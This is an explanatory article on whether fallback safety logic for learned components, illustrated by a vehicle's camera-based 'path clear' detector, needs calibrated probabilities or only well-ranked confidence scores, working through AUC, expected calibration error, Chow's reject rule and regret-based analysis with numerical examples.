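# Whether safety logic needs calibrated probabilities or only well-ranked confidence scores

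## Confidence scores, fallback thresholds, ranking and calibration

A learned component is software that gets its behavior from example data instead of from rules an engineer wrote. Many such components give each output a confidence score, a number that indicates how much to trust that output. In a machine that can hurt people, safety logic uses the output and its score to decide whether the machine acts normally or switches to a fallback, a safer action such as braking, assuming the worst case or handing control to a person. Usually, the fallback takes over when the score is below a set threshold.

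Researchers disagree about whether safety logic needs calibrated confidence scores or only well-ranked ones. Scores are well ranked if riskier outputs get lower scores than safer ones, whatever the values. They are calibrated if a stated 1% chance of error means that one such output in a hundred is wrong.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives a standard example of a self-driving car that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians and other obstructions, and that should rely more on its other sensors for braking when the network is unsure. In the simpler version used here, a camera-based component on a road vehicle reports "path clear" several times a second and gives each report a score between 0 and 1. The vehicle drives on if the score is at or above a threshold and brakes if it is below. The dangerous mistake is a "path clear" report when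 something is in the road, and a report's error probability is the true probability of that mistake.

The score usually comes from the network's last layer, where the softmax function turns raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest looks like a probability, and developers often use it as one. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020), explain that this is risky because the training labels put all the probability on the correct class, which pushes the network toward overconfidence. A confidence score also doesn't have to look like a probability. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), include any function meant to separate a classifier's failures from its correct predictions.

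### Coverage and selective risk

Suppose engineers collect 1,000 "path clear" reports on a test track, check each one against what was in the road, and find that 20 are wrong. The scores in this example take only four values to keep the arithmetic short.

| Confidence score | Reports | Wrong reports | Error frequency at this score | Coverage with the threshold here | Selective risk with the threshold here |
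|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.998 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 80% | 0.5% |
| 0.995 | 150 | 6 | 4% | 95% | 1.05% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 100% | 2% |

Coverage is the share of reports that the safety logic accepts, so the vehicle does not brake. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted reports. With the threshold at 0.998, the safety logic accepts 800 of the 1,000 reports, and four of those 800 are wrong, which gives a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 0.5%. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The right operating point on that curve depends on how harmful a needless stop is compared with a collision.

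*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares each classifier's curve with that of an ideal one that makes the same errors but ranks them all last. For a component that is right 98% of the time, the ideal would have zero selective risk at every coverage up to 98%. The component in the table has a selective risk of 1.05% at 95% coverage, all of it due to imperfect ranking. Some of this risk may be unavoidable, because some camera images are ambiguous and no score could tell which of those the component will get wrong. At full coverage the ranking makes no difference, because the vehicle accepts everything.

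### Ranking and its usual measure

Ranking is how well the scores place correct outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve plots, for every threshold, the share of correct outputs that the safety logic accepts against the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, which is how *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) defines it. For failure detection, the positive cases are the correct outputs. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and a score unrelated to the outcome gets 0.5.

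The running case has 980 correct reports and 20 wrong ones, which makes 19,600 pairs of one correct and one wrong report. The correct report has the higher score in 15,673 pairs, and the scores tie in another 2,654. Counting each tie as half gives 17,000 out of 19,600, an AUC of about 0.87.

Jaeger and colleagues object to using AUC alone to compare methods of failure detection. Some methods change how the classifier trains, and therefore which outputs it gets wrong, so each method is tested on a different set of errors. A method could raise its AUC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors were easy to spot. They prefer the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages selective risk over all thresholds and so penalizes both the classifier's errors and the failure to catch them. A vehicle maker choosing between two components would want to know how often each one errs and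 how well its confidence scores flag those errors.

### Calibration and its usual measure

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Guo and colleagues call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every p, its predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 are expected to be correct.

The calibration curve maps each score to the error frequency observed at that score. In the running case, the first and fourth columns of the table give the whole curve. A score of 0.98 implies a 2% error probability if it is read as a probability, but 20% of the reports with that score are wrong. Across all 1,000 reports, the error probabilities implied by the scores add up to fewer than three expected errors, but there were twenty.

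Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the curve in one number. Cases are sorted into bins by score, and the ECE is the average gap between confidence and the actual share of correct outputs in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the cases. With one bin for each score value, the gaps in the table are 0.1, 0.8, 3.5 and 18 percentage points, and the ECE is about 1.7 points. The 18-point gap adds only 0.9 points to the ECE because just 5% of the reports fall in that bin. For high-risk applications, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 18 points here.

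ECE and maximum calibration error both depend on how the scores are binned. Guo and colleagues describe the common method of using equal-width bins. With ten such bins, all four scores in the table fall in the top one, between 0.9 and 1. The ECE stays at 1.7 points, but the maximum calibration error drops from 18 points to 1.7, which hides the poorly calibrated group at 0.98. Scores in a safety-critical component are likely to crowd near 1, so this problem is likely to arise in practice. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) also notes that binning makes ECE a biased estimate of the true calibration error.

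### Either property without the other

If 2% of the component's reports are wrong and it gives every report an error probability of 2%, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't rank the reports at all. The AUC is 0.5, and any threshold makes the vehicle brake either at every report or at none. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, built such a predictor as a control in one of their experiments by giving every case the base rate, which is how often the event of interest occurs in a given setting. A report from a foggy night and one from a clear noon surely have different error probabilities, and the constant score hides the difference. The spread of true error probabilities among cases that share a score is called grouping loss.

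Calibration can also change while the ranking stays the same. The engineers can recalibrate the original scores, which means adjusting them after training to match observed frequencies. They can do this by replacing each score with the error frequency from the table, so that the component outputs error probabilities of 0.2%, 1%, 4% and 20%. The ECE on these 1,000 reports then falls to zero. If someone squares these probabilities, they become 0.0004%, 0.01%, 0.16% and 4%, in the same order as before. The AUC is still 0.87 and the risk-coverage curve is unchanged, but the probabilities now imply about two errors per thousand reports when there are twenty.

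Squaring is a monotone rescaling, which changes the score values but not the order of the cases. Such a rescaling does not change AUC. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) lists invariance under every strictly increasing transformation among AUC's basic properties. Prati and Johari checked this on real predictions by raising the probabilities from a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to 25 different powers between 0.2 and 5. AUC was exactly the same for all 25. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), was best at a power of 0.93, which is nearly the same as leaving the probabilities unchanged, and got worse in both directions.

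The rescaling does matter to safety logic that keeps its old threshold. Suppose the vehicle brakes whenever the stated error probability exceeds 2%. With the recalibrated values, it accepts the two safest groups, 800 reports with a selective risk of 0.5%. Squaring those values brings the third group under 2% as well, which raises coverage to 95% and roughly doubles selective risk, to 1.05%. If the engineers lower the threshold to 0.04%, the square of 2%, the vehicle accepts the same 800 reports.

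Real classifiers can also be well calibrated without ranking well. In *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), logistic regression and support vector machines gave well-calibrated probabilities but came only 15th to 17th by AUC. Rabanser and Papernot applied temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a single number before the softmax step, to three image classifiers with 100 classes. This improved ECE on all three but left their distance from the ideal order largely unchanged.

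Temperature scaling does not change the ranking of inputs when there are only two classes, such as "clear" and "blocked". With more than two, it can reorder some cases, as Rabanser and Papernot point out, though the effect is small. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* states that temperature scaling never affects the ranking, which is right only for two classes. Methods that round scores into a few bins do not reverse any pair, but they create ties, and the choice among tied cases is then effectively random.

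*Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* proves that if a score is calibrated and orders cases exactly by their true probabilities, it equals the true probability for every case. Calibration alone does not guarantee this, as the constant 2% score shows.

### The score as a runtime diagnostic

Safety engineers reach the confidence score differently. Aravantinos and Schlicht describe a process that starts with hazards to the whole vehicle and only later reaches a particular neural network. By then the network has requirements, each with an integrity level that sets how rigorous the engineers must be. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades these levels from A to D. If design and testing cannot make a failure rare enough, the engineers add a mechanism that detects the fault and reacts to it while the vehicle is driving. A confidence score with a threshold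 can do the detecting, and braking is the reaction.

This approach uses three terms. A safety function is an action, such as stopping the vehicle before it reaches an obstacle, that automatic protection must carry out correctly to control a particular hazard. Diagnostic coverage is the share of faults that the detection mechanism catches. Safety standards set a target failure rate, which is the highest rate of dangerous failures a safety function may have, for instance per hour of operation.

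Diagnostic coverage is the share of wrong reports the vehicle catches, whereas coverage in the earlier table is the share of all reports it accepts. Raising the threshold increases the first and reduces the second. At a threshold of 0.995, the vehicle accepts 95% of reports and catches 10 of the 20 wrong ones, a diagnostic coverage of 50%. At 0.999, it accepts 50% of reports and catches 19 of the 20 wrong ones, a diagnostic coverage of 95%.

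Runtime diagnostics traditionally guard against random hardware faults, whereas a neural network is software and produces the same output for the same input. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that the network's errors still look much like random faults to an engineer, because shifting a pedestrian slightly within an image may change the output, and nobody can predict when.

They also conclude that, because a fault is either present or absent, a continuous score is only a tool for deciding whether there is one. They think the most promising way to validate the score is to set thresholds for specific faults, treating a missed pedestrian and a missed bicycle separately, and count how many of each the threshold catches on a test set. It is then unnecessary to establish what the number itself means in reality. They leave open how such a score might help arbitrate between components that contradict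 each other.

### The two views

On the first view, safety logic needs only well-ranked scores. Jaeger and colleagues defend this view for every use that only separates more confident cases from less confident ones. Engineers can tune the threshold on validation data until, for example, at most 5% of accepted outputs are wrong or the fallback handles no more than 20% of cases, without treating the score as a probability.

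On the second view, the score must be a true probability if safety logic combines it with other scores, compares it over time or counts it against a risk budget. A risk budget is a numerical limit on dangerous failures that engineers divide among the parts of a system or over its operating time. Guo and colleagues give the example of networks whose outputs feed other probabilistic models, and *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* describes a self-driving car whose separate components have to supply comparable probabilities.

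## The expected cost of a fallback threshold

Both sides agree that if the safety logic had the true error probability of every output, it should fall back whenever accepting the output has a higher expected cost than falling back. They disagree about what to do with a score that only estimates that probability.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a stop costs the road vehicle 1 unit, for the delay and the risk that the car behind runs into it. Accepting a wrong "path clear" report costs 100 units on average, and accepting a correct one costs nothing. If a report has error probability p, accepting it costs 100p on average and braking costs 1, so braking is cheaper once p is above 0.01. In general, if a fallback costs F and an accepted error costs E, the safety logic should fall back when

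p ≥ F / E.

The rule comes from early work on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule, now called Chow's rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that when accepting and rejecting have the same expected cost, both are equally good. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) requires a rejection to cost more than a correct output and less than an error. Without these limits, the rule could have a vehicle never brake because stopping costs more than a collision, or never move because stopping costs nothing.

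Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general form for any choice between two actions. Each action can meet either of two situations, which makes four costs. Here the actions are accepting and falling back, and the report is either correct or wrong. Write A₀ and A₁ for the cost of accepting a correct and a wrong report, and F₀ and F₁ for the cost of falling back on them. The threshold t is then

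t = (F₀ − A₀) / K, where K = (F₀ − A₀) + (A₁ − F₁).

With the vehicle's costs, K is 1 + 99 = 100 and t is 0.01, as before. The longer formula is useful when the fallback doesn't always work. If the vehicle sometimes brakes too late, so that braking after a wrong report still costs 20 on average, K drops to 81 and the threshold rises to about 0.012, which makes braking worthwhile slightly less often.

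Elkan also shows that multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the best decisions. Engineers therefore only have to decide how many stops they would accept to avoid one wrong "path clear" report (100 in this example), without pricing a collision in money.

Measuring costs from different starting points is an easy mistake to make. Elkan's example is the cost table that came with a well-known German credit dataset. It assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to turning away a bad one. But turning away either customer has the same effect on the bank's cash, so those last two costs must be equal. If both are 1, the bank should refuse a loan when the chance of default reaches 20%, whereas the original table implies 17%. The same mistake is tempting with a vehicle, where someone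 might count the cost of a stop only when the stop is needless. With costs of 1 and 100, this would barely move the threshold, from 0.01 to 0.0099.

The cost of a fallback depends on the machine. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that rejects a classifier's output when it looks uncertain. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues think an obstacle or pedestrian detector in a car may do better to reject an output than to get it wrong, even though the rejection will probably trigger emergency braking. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its designers need another response to a rejected output, which will have a different cost.

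Chow's rule also gives some support to the view that ranking is enough. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold. With a rejection cost of 0.2, a classifier that is more than 80% sure of a label should give that label, whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. Likewise, the vehicle needs to brake whether a report's error probability is 2% or 30%, so it doesn't have to tell the two apart.

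### Using stated probabilities at face value

Engineers rarely know the true error probabilities. The simplest substitute is to use the component's stated probabilities in Chow's rule as if they were true, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* calls a plug-in rule.

Suppose a second camera component attaches an error probability to each report, so a high number now means a risky report. It has made 10,000 "path clear" reports, using only four different probabilities. The engineers know how often the reports at each probability are wrong.

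| Band | Reports | Stated error probability | True error probability | Expected errors | Cost of accepting all | Cost of braking for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 12 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| B | 2,500 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 50 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 80 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| D | 500 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 150 | 15,000 | 500 |

If the vehicle applies the 0.01 threshold to the stated probabilities, it accepts bands A and B, which are below the threshold, and brakes for C and D. The total cost is 1,200 + 5,000 + 1,000 + 500 = 7,700, compared with 10,000 for braking at every report and 29,200 for accepting every report. But the reports in band B are wrong 2% of the time, twice the threshold, so braking for band B as well reduces the total to 5,200.

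Checking the error rate of all accepted reports together wouldn't reveal the mistake. If the vehicle takes the scores at face value, it accepts 8,500 reports, of which 62 are wrong. The selective risk is therefore 0.73%, below the 1% threshold. But the threshold applies to each group of reports that share a score, and the many correct reports in band A lower the combined rate enough to mask the errors in band B.

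Khokhar and colleagues judge a safety monitor by its diagnostic coverage and by the share of its rejections that are errors. If the vehicle takes its confidence scores at face value, it brakes for 230 of the 292 wrong reports, or 79%, and 15% of its stops follow a wrong report. If it also brakes for band B, it catches 96% of the wrong reports, but only 7% of its stops follow one. Because one measure improves and the other gets worse, an engineer needs the costs to see that the change reduces the total cost by about a third.

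*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns that Chow's rule isn't appropriate when the scores are estimated from data and therefore inexact. The four bands show why, but the problem is in the probabilities given to the rule, which is still right for any group of reports whose true error frequency is known.

### Recalibrating the score or moving the threshold

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, proved that the best way to make a decision from a score alone is to recalibrate it and then apply the cost-based threshold. They write that people commonly accept recalibration as good for decisions, but that they knew of no earlier proof for this setting.

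A rule that uses only the score must treat all reports with the same score s alike. The average error probability of those reports is c(s), the value of the calibration curve at s. Accepting such a report has an expected cost of 100 × c(s) and braking has a cost of 1, so the vehicle should brake when c(s) is at least 0.01. Recalibration replaces s with c(s), and the old threshold of 0.01 then gives the right decision for every score value. In the example, the recalibrated values are 0.002, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.3, so the vehicle accepts only band A.

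Miscalibration regret is the extra expected cost of any other decision based on the same score. For a report with score s, Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that it is

K × |c(s) − t| if the decision differs from the best one, and 0 if it is the same.

In band B the decision differs, and the regret is 100 × |0.02 − 0.01| = 1 per report. Over 2,500 reports this comes to 2,500, which is the gap between 7,700 and 5,200. The other three bands add no regret, although their stated probabilities are also wrong. In band D, for example, the stated probability is 10% and the true probability is 30%, but the vehicle brakes either way.

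This makes ECE, the usual measure of calibration, a poor guide to expected cost. The four bands have an ECE of about 2.1 percentage points. Band D accounts for almost half of that but adds no regret, while band B accounts for about a fifth and causes all of the regret. A developer who worked only on lowering the ECE would probably start with band D, which would not reduce the regret.

Instead of recalibrating the scores, a designer can move the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that this does equally well if the calibration curve never decreases, which means that a higher stated error probability never goes with a lower true one. The new threshold is the lowest score at which the curve is at or above the cost-based threshold. In the example, that is a stated probability of 0.004. A vehicle that brakes at 0.004 or above makes the same 4,000 stops as one with recalibrated scores,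 at the same cost of 5,200.

Elkan had given similar advice for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats its input features as independent. Its probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1, but it tends to rank cases correctly, so Elkan recommends finding a different threshold by experiment. For classifiers in general, the same paper recommends computing decisions from the probability estimates. With a single threshold and fixed costs, the two methods lead to the same decisions when the ranking is correct.

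The equivalence fails if the curve falls anywhere. Suppose sun glare makes the component output a high error probability for reports that are nearly always correct, so that band C has a true error probability of 0.004 instead of 0.08. The vehicle should now accept bands A and C and brake for B and D, at a cost of 1,200 + 2,500 + 400 + 500 = 4,600. No single threshold can do this, because band B has a lower stated probability than band C. The best single threshold still makes the vehicle brake for B, C and D, which costs 5,200. The regret formula again gives the extra 600, as 1,000 reports × 100 × |0.004 − 0.01|.

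Recalibration has this advantage only if the method can fit a curve that falls as well as rises. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, fits a curve that never decreases, so it would merge bands B and C into one group with an error probability of about 1.5%. The vehicle would then brake for both, as it does with the single threshold. Histogram binning, which gives each range of scores its own observed error frequency, would keep the two bands separate.

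Perez-Lebel and colleagues add that recalibrating and moving the threshold take the same amount of work, because both require an estimate of the calibration curve. This holds even if engineers try out thresholds on validation data and keep the one with the lowest cost, without drawing a curve, because each trial relies on the same counts. To test whether the vehicle should brake for band B, they compare 100 times the number of errors in that band with the number of reports in it, which is the same as checking whether the error frequency is above 0.01.

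A small validation set can therefore cause the same error in both methods. With 1,000 validation reports instead of 10,000, about 250 would fall in band B and about five of those would be wrong. By chance, about one sample in eight would contain two or fewer wrong reports in band B. The estimated error frequency would then be 0.8% or less, so both a recalibrated score and a threshold tuned on that sample would let band B through. Engineers who need a guaranteed error rate from a limited sample have to set the threshold with a margin for sampling error.

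Sometimes the engineers can't estimate the curve and trust only that the stated probabilities are off by no more than some amount. For this case, Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, suggest choosing the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret over all predictors within that limit. In their example, a treatment does 19 times as much good to a patient who needs it as harm to one who doesn't, so it is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 5%. If a patient's predicted risk is 4% and the prediction is exactly right, the doctor shouldn't treat. If the prediction may be wrong, treating is the safer choice, because missing a patient who needs the treatment does more damage than treating one who doesn't.

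They derive formulas for this threshold that depend only on the costs and the size of the possible miscalibration. It differs from the ordinary threshold when the costs are uneven enough. They tested it on predictions of bad outcomes after traumatic brain injury and found realistic cases where the more cautious threshold gave better decisions. The vehicle's costs are even more uneven. Braking for a report can waste at most 1 unit, while accepting a wrong one can waste up to 99, so doubt about the stated probabilities is a reason to brake earlier. Justifying the assumed limit on miscalibration still usually takes data as well.

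The regret formula also depends on the costs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that a score used as is has zero miscalibration regret at every threshold only if it is perfectly calibrated. A moved threshold is right for one ratio of costs, so it can be wrong when costs vary by situation.

### Risky reports that share a score with safe ones

Recalibrating the scores and moving the threshold both treat all reports in a band the same way. Suppose that 100 of the 6,000 reports in band A come from night driving and have a true error probability of 0.06. The other 5,900 reports have an error probability of about 0.001, and the average for the band is still 0.002. Accepting the night reports costs 100 × 0.06 × 100 = 600. Braking for them instead would cost 100, which could reduce the total by 500.

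No threshold on this score can achieve that saving. The night reports have the same stated probability as the 5,900 safe reports, so to brake for them the vehicle would have to brake for all of band A, at a cost of 6,000 instead of 1,200. Recalibration doesn't help because it gives the whole band one value, 0.002, which is correct on average. The component is then perfectly calibrated but still accepts 100 reports that are six times as risky as the threshold allows.

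The night reports give band A a grouping loss of about 0.000057. Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure this loss as the variance of the true error probabilities, which is the average squared distance of those probabilities from their mean.

The grouping loss doesn't fix the extra cost, because the cost also depends on where the true probabilities lie. If all the reports in a band are below the threshold, accepting them all is right however much they differ from each other. Regret arises only when some are on the other side of the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore give a lower and an upper bound. Write G for the grouping loss of a band and c for its average error probability. The regret per report is at least

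K × (G − V), or 0 if G is smaller than V,

where V is c × (t − c) if c is below the threshold and (1 − c) × (c − t) if it is above. V is the most variance that a band can have while all its true probabilities stay on one side of the threshold. The regret per report is at most

½ × K × (√(G + (c − t)²) − |c − t|).

For band A, V is 0.002 × 0.008 = 0.000016. The lower bound is about 0.004 per report, or 25 for the whole band, and the upper bound is about 0.15 per report, or 900 for the band. The true figure of 500 falls within this wide range. The researchers use the midpoint of the bounds, about 460 here, as a single estimate.

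Both bounds are largest for bands whose average is close to the threshold. If a band's average error probability were exactly 0.01, any difference among its reports would put some of them on the wrong side, so some regret would be certain. If miscalibration leads to a wrong decision far from the threshold, it usually matters more, because regret grows with the distance from c to t. A team choosing where to collect more data would do well to start with the scores near its threshold.

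The engineers need information beyond the score to find the night reports. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the cases into regions of similar inputs and estimate the error frequency separately for each combination of score and region. This correction, which they call grouping loss adaptive recalibration (GLAR), is a form of multicalibration, which means calibrating a score within many subgroups as well as overall. In the example, separate counts for day and night would give night reports in band A an error probability of 0.06, and the vehicle would brake for them. Using a single region gives ordinary recalibration, while very small regions contain too few cases for a reliable estimate.

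Other researchers have found the same problem when dividing predictions simply by class. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds gave a better trade-off than a single one on images from several remote-sensing instruments. A component that reports either "path clear" or "path blocked" could have a separate threshold for each.

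Tae and Lee (2026), in *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection*, studied systems that judge how well a web page or product matches a search. Even after calibration, judgments with the same confidence were correct at different rates for different predicted labels. For each label, they fitted a separate increasing curve from confidence to the chance of being correct, and used the curves only to decide which judgments to trust. Across six datasets, this improved the ordering of judgments by risk and, on average, the accuracy of those the system kept when it sent the rest to a fallback. The predictions and the ECE did not change. Most of the gain came from treating the labels separately, as expected, because a single increasing curve for all labels would not change the order of the cases.

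### Experiments with hate-speech classifiers

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their regret estimates on hate speech classifiers, using 6 pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 cost-based thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. The costs have the same structure as in the vehicle example. A platform that misses hate speech damages its reputation, and one that wrongly flags a harmless post loses content and users.

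They then applied nine methods for improving a trained model. Five were recalibration methods, and the others were GLAR, fine-tuning of only the model's last layer, and two versions of stacking, in which a second model learns from the inputs and the first model's output. For each combination of model, dataset and threshold, they compared the estimated regret with the method's actual gain.

| Estimate | Gain that it should predict | r² of the estimate | r² of other measures |
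|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration regret | Isotonic regression over the original scores | 0.88 | very low for ECE and similar measures |
| Grouping regret | Fine-tuning, stacking or GLAR over isotonic regression | about 0.5 | 0.1 or less |
| Sum of the two regrets | Fine-tuning over the original scores | 0.83 | 0.2 or less for ECE, Brier score and AUC |

Here r² is the share of the variation in the gain that the estimate accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The miscalibration regret predicted the gain from isotonic regression almost one for one. ECE predicted the gain poorly because, as the four bands illustrate, a model can have large calibration errors that never change a decision at the threshold in use. For fine-tuning, the miscalibration regret alone had an r² of only 0.6 because it leaves out any gains beyond recalibration.

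The result for the grouping regret is weaker partly because the true regret can be anywhere between the bounds. The gains were also usually higher than the estimate. Perez-Lebel and colleagues expected this because their method detects only differences between the regions it has drawn. If a team divides its reports by time of day but the errors depend on rain, the estimated grouping loss will look small.

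Isotonic regression, one of the simplest recalibration methods compared, gave larger gains than the four others, including two newer and more elaborate ones, and ran at least ten times faster. Fine-tuning and stacking did better than any recalibration method but needed more computing time. Stacking with boosted trees took about ten million times as long as isotonic regression. GLAR took less time than fine-tuning and stacking but gave smaller gains. The researchers conclude that better recalibration methods often don't lead to better decisions, and that further work should go into reducing the grouping regret.

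Based on these results, they suggest that a team first estimate the total regret for its own costs. If the regret is close to zero, the model can stay as it is. If most of it comes from miscalibration, recalibration is enough. Otherwise, the team has to weigh the expected gain from something like fine-tuning against the cost, which includes the risk of deploying a changed model. If the regret is low but the decisions are still not good enough, the team needs more informative inputs, such as another sensor.

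These numbers may not carry over to safety logic. The experiment dealt with hate speech rather than obstacles on a road, and its thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.99, while a dangerous error would put the threshold at the very low end of that range or below it. The experiment estimated the calibration curve from 15 bins with equal numbers of cases. With 10,000 reports, each bin would hold about 667, and a bin at a threshold of 0.01 would contain only six or seven errors. The theory still holds at such a threshold, but the estimates would be much less precise, and estimating the grouping loss requires even finer counts.

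### How the choice of threshold determines the right metric

So far, the engineers have had one component and fixed costs. If they have to compare components before they know the costs, they need a metric that averages over the possible costs. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) shows that the right metric depends on how someone will later set the threshold. A model that only gives scores has no expected cost until there is a rule, called a threshold choice method, for turning the scores into decisions.

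They illustrate this with two models tested on the same data, a naive Bayes model with an AUC of 0.791 and a decision tree with an AUC of 0.671. The naive Bayes model ranks the cases better, but its Brier score is worse (0.328 against 0.231, where lower is better). To see which model gives the lower loss in use, they averaged each model's loss over all values of the cost proportion, weighted equally. The cost proportion measures how costly one type of error is relative to the other.

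| How the threshold is set | Expected loss, naive Bayes | Expected loss, decision tree | Matching metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 | Accuracy |
| At the value that the costs imply (score-driven) | 0.328 | 0.231 | Brier score |
| So that the share of cases flagged equals the cost proportion (rate-driven) | 0.188 | 0.248 | AUC |

The decision tree has the lower expected loss with the first two methods, and the naive Bayes model has the lower loss with the third. The expected losses in the second row are exactly the Brier scores. The method in that row treats the scores as probabilities, so miscalibration increases its loss. The rate-driven method uses only the order of the cases and flags a certain share of them, starting with the riskiest, and its expected loss is a linear function of the AUC. The naive Bayes model has the worse Brier score, but it has the lowest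 loss in the table when its threshold depends on ranks.

Much of the disagreement about calibration may therefore come from different assumptions about how the threshold is set. People who expect the safety logic to apply a cost-based threshold directly to the stated probabilities have good reason to judge a component by its Brier score, while those who expect the threshold to come from a quota, such as a limit on how many images a human reviewer can check, have good reason to use AUC. The statistician David Hand had criticized AUC, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that many people read his criticism too broadly, because it applied only when someone picks the best possible threshold for each cost ratio.

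Tuning the threshold on validation data is closest to that last case. The matching metric is refinement loss, the part of the Brier score that remains after removing the loss from miscalibration, rather than AUC or the full Brier score. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculate it from the convex hull of the ROC curve, which fills in the curve's dents. They call the result an optimistic and unrealistic limit on the expected loss, presumably because the best threshold on one dataset is rarely the best on the next.

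All these results average over cost ratios, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that weighting every cost proportion equally may be unrealistic in many situations. It doesn't fit the vehicle, where one kind of error always costs far more than the other. Applied literally to the vehicle's costs, the rate-driven method would make it brake at 99% of reports, at a cost of 9,920, compared with 7,700 for taking the stated probabilities at face value. When engineers know the costs, they can instead compare components by expected cost at the threshold they will use.

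## The case that good ranking is enough

Once engineers have fixed a threshold, whether the fallback triggers depends only on whether a score is above or below it. Researchers who think good ranking is enough base their case on this. They accept that the harm errors cause matters, but argue that engineers can set the threshold by counting errors on labeled data, even if the scores are not accurate probabilities.

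### The argument from use

Jaeger and colleagues argue that the need for calibration depends on how a score will be used. They think calibration is useful when a person reads the value, or when a rule refers to it directly, such as one that rejects any case with a risk above 0.8. It also helps someone judge whether a classifier suits a whole dataset. They consider a threshold tuned on validation data enough for every use that doesn't rely on the raw value.

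Jaeger and colleagues also ask what guarantee of reliable decisions a practitioner gets from measuring an ECE of 0.11 on ordinary test data. The figure gives no such guarantee, because an average gap between confidence and accuracy doesn't show how many errors will pass a given threshold. This objection applies to ECE but not to the calibration curve, which shows where to set a cost-based threshold.

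Jaeger and colleagues also object to how researchers compare confidence scores. Measures such as the Brier score combine ranking and calibration, and they apply only to outputs that are already probabilities. This excludes scores that might rank failures well, such as how much a network's answer varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off. Jaeger and colleagues would treat calibration as a separate task. When they converted such scores to probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, some were about as well calibrated as the softmax output. A team that needs probabilities could therefore choose the score that ranks best and convert it afterwards.

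One practical problem with ranking is rounding. The softmax function often produces values so close to 1 that a computer stores them as exactly 1, which erases the order among the most confident cases. Jaeger and colleagues measured this on a vision transformer, a type of image-recognition network, that classified photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The AUC for detecting failures was 0.86 with the usual 32-bit numbers, 0.95 with 64-bit numbers and 0.69 with 16-bit numbers. The classifier was almost 99% accurate, and a component good enough for a vehicle would probably be at least as confident. They recommend using 64-bit numbers or applying temperature scaling before the softmax step, in this case to preserve the ranking.

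### Counting detected faults

Aravantinos and Schlicht reach a similar position from safety engineering, where a fault is either present or absent. They imagine two classifiers that both recognize a pedestrian but report different uncertainties, and ask how anyone could tell which number is better. Nobody knows the true uncertainty for a single scene, so the numbers are hard to check. A statistician would repeat the experiment and look at the spread of results, but a neural network gives the same answer every time for the same input. Some methods create a spread by sampling many slightly different networks, but then the only evidence comes from the networks themselves. People could label the uncertainty in test images, for example by marking a margin around each object's edge, but the labels would miss the uncertainty that comes from the network's own limitations.

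Because of these difficulties, they prefer to count how many faults a threshold catches. The engineers first have to define the faults precisely, which takes more than listing missed pedestrians and missed bicycles separately. For example, an error in an object's estimated heading might count as one fault if it is under 5° and another if it is under 10°, with different integrity levels. If the diagnostic coverage for a fault is too low, the vehicle needs further protection.

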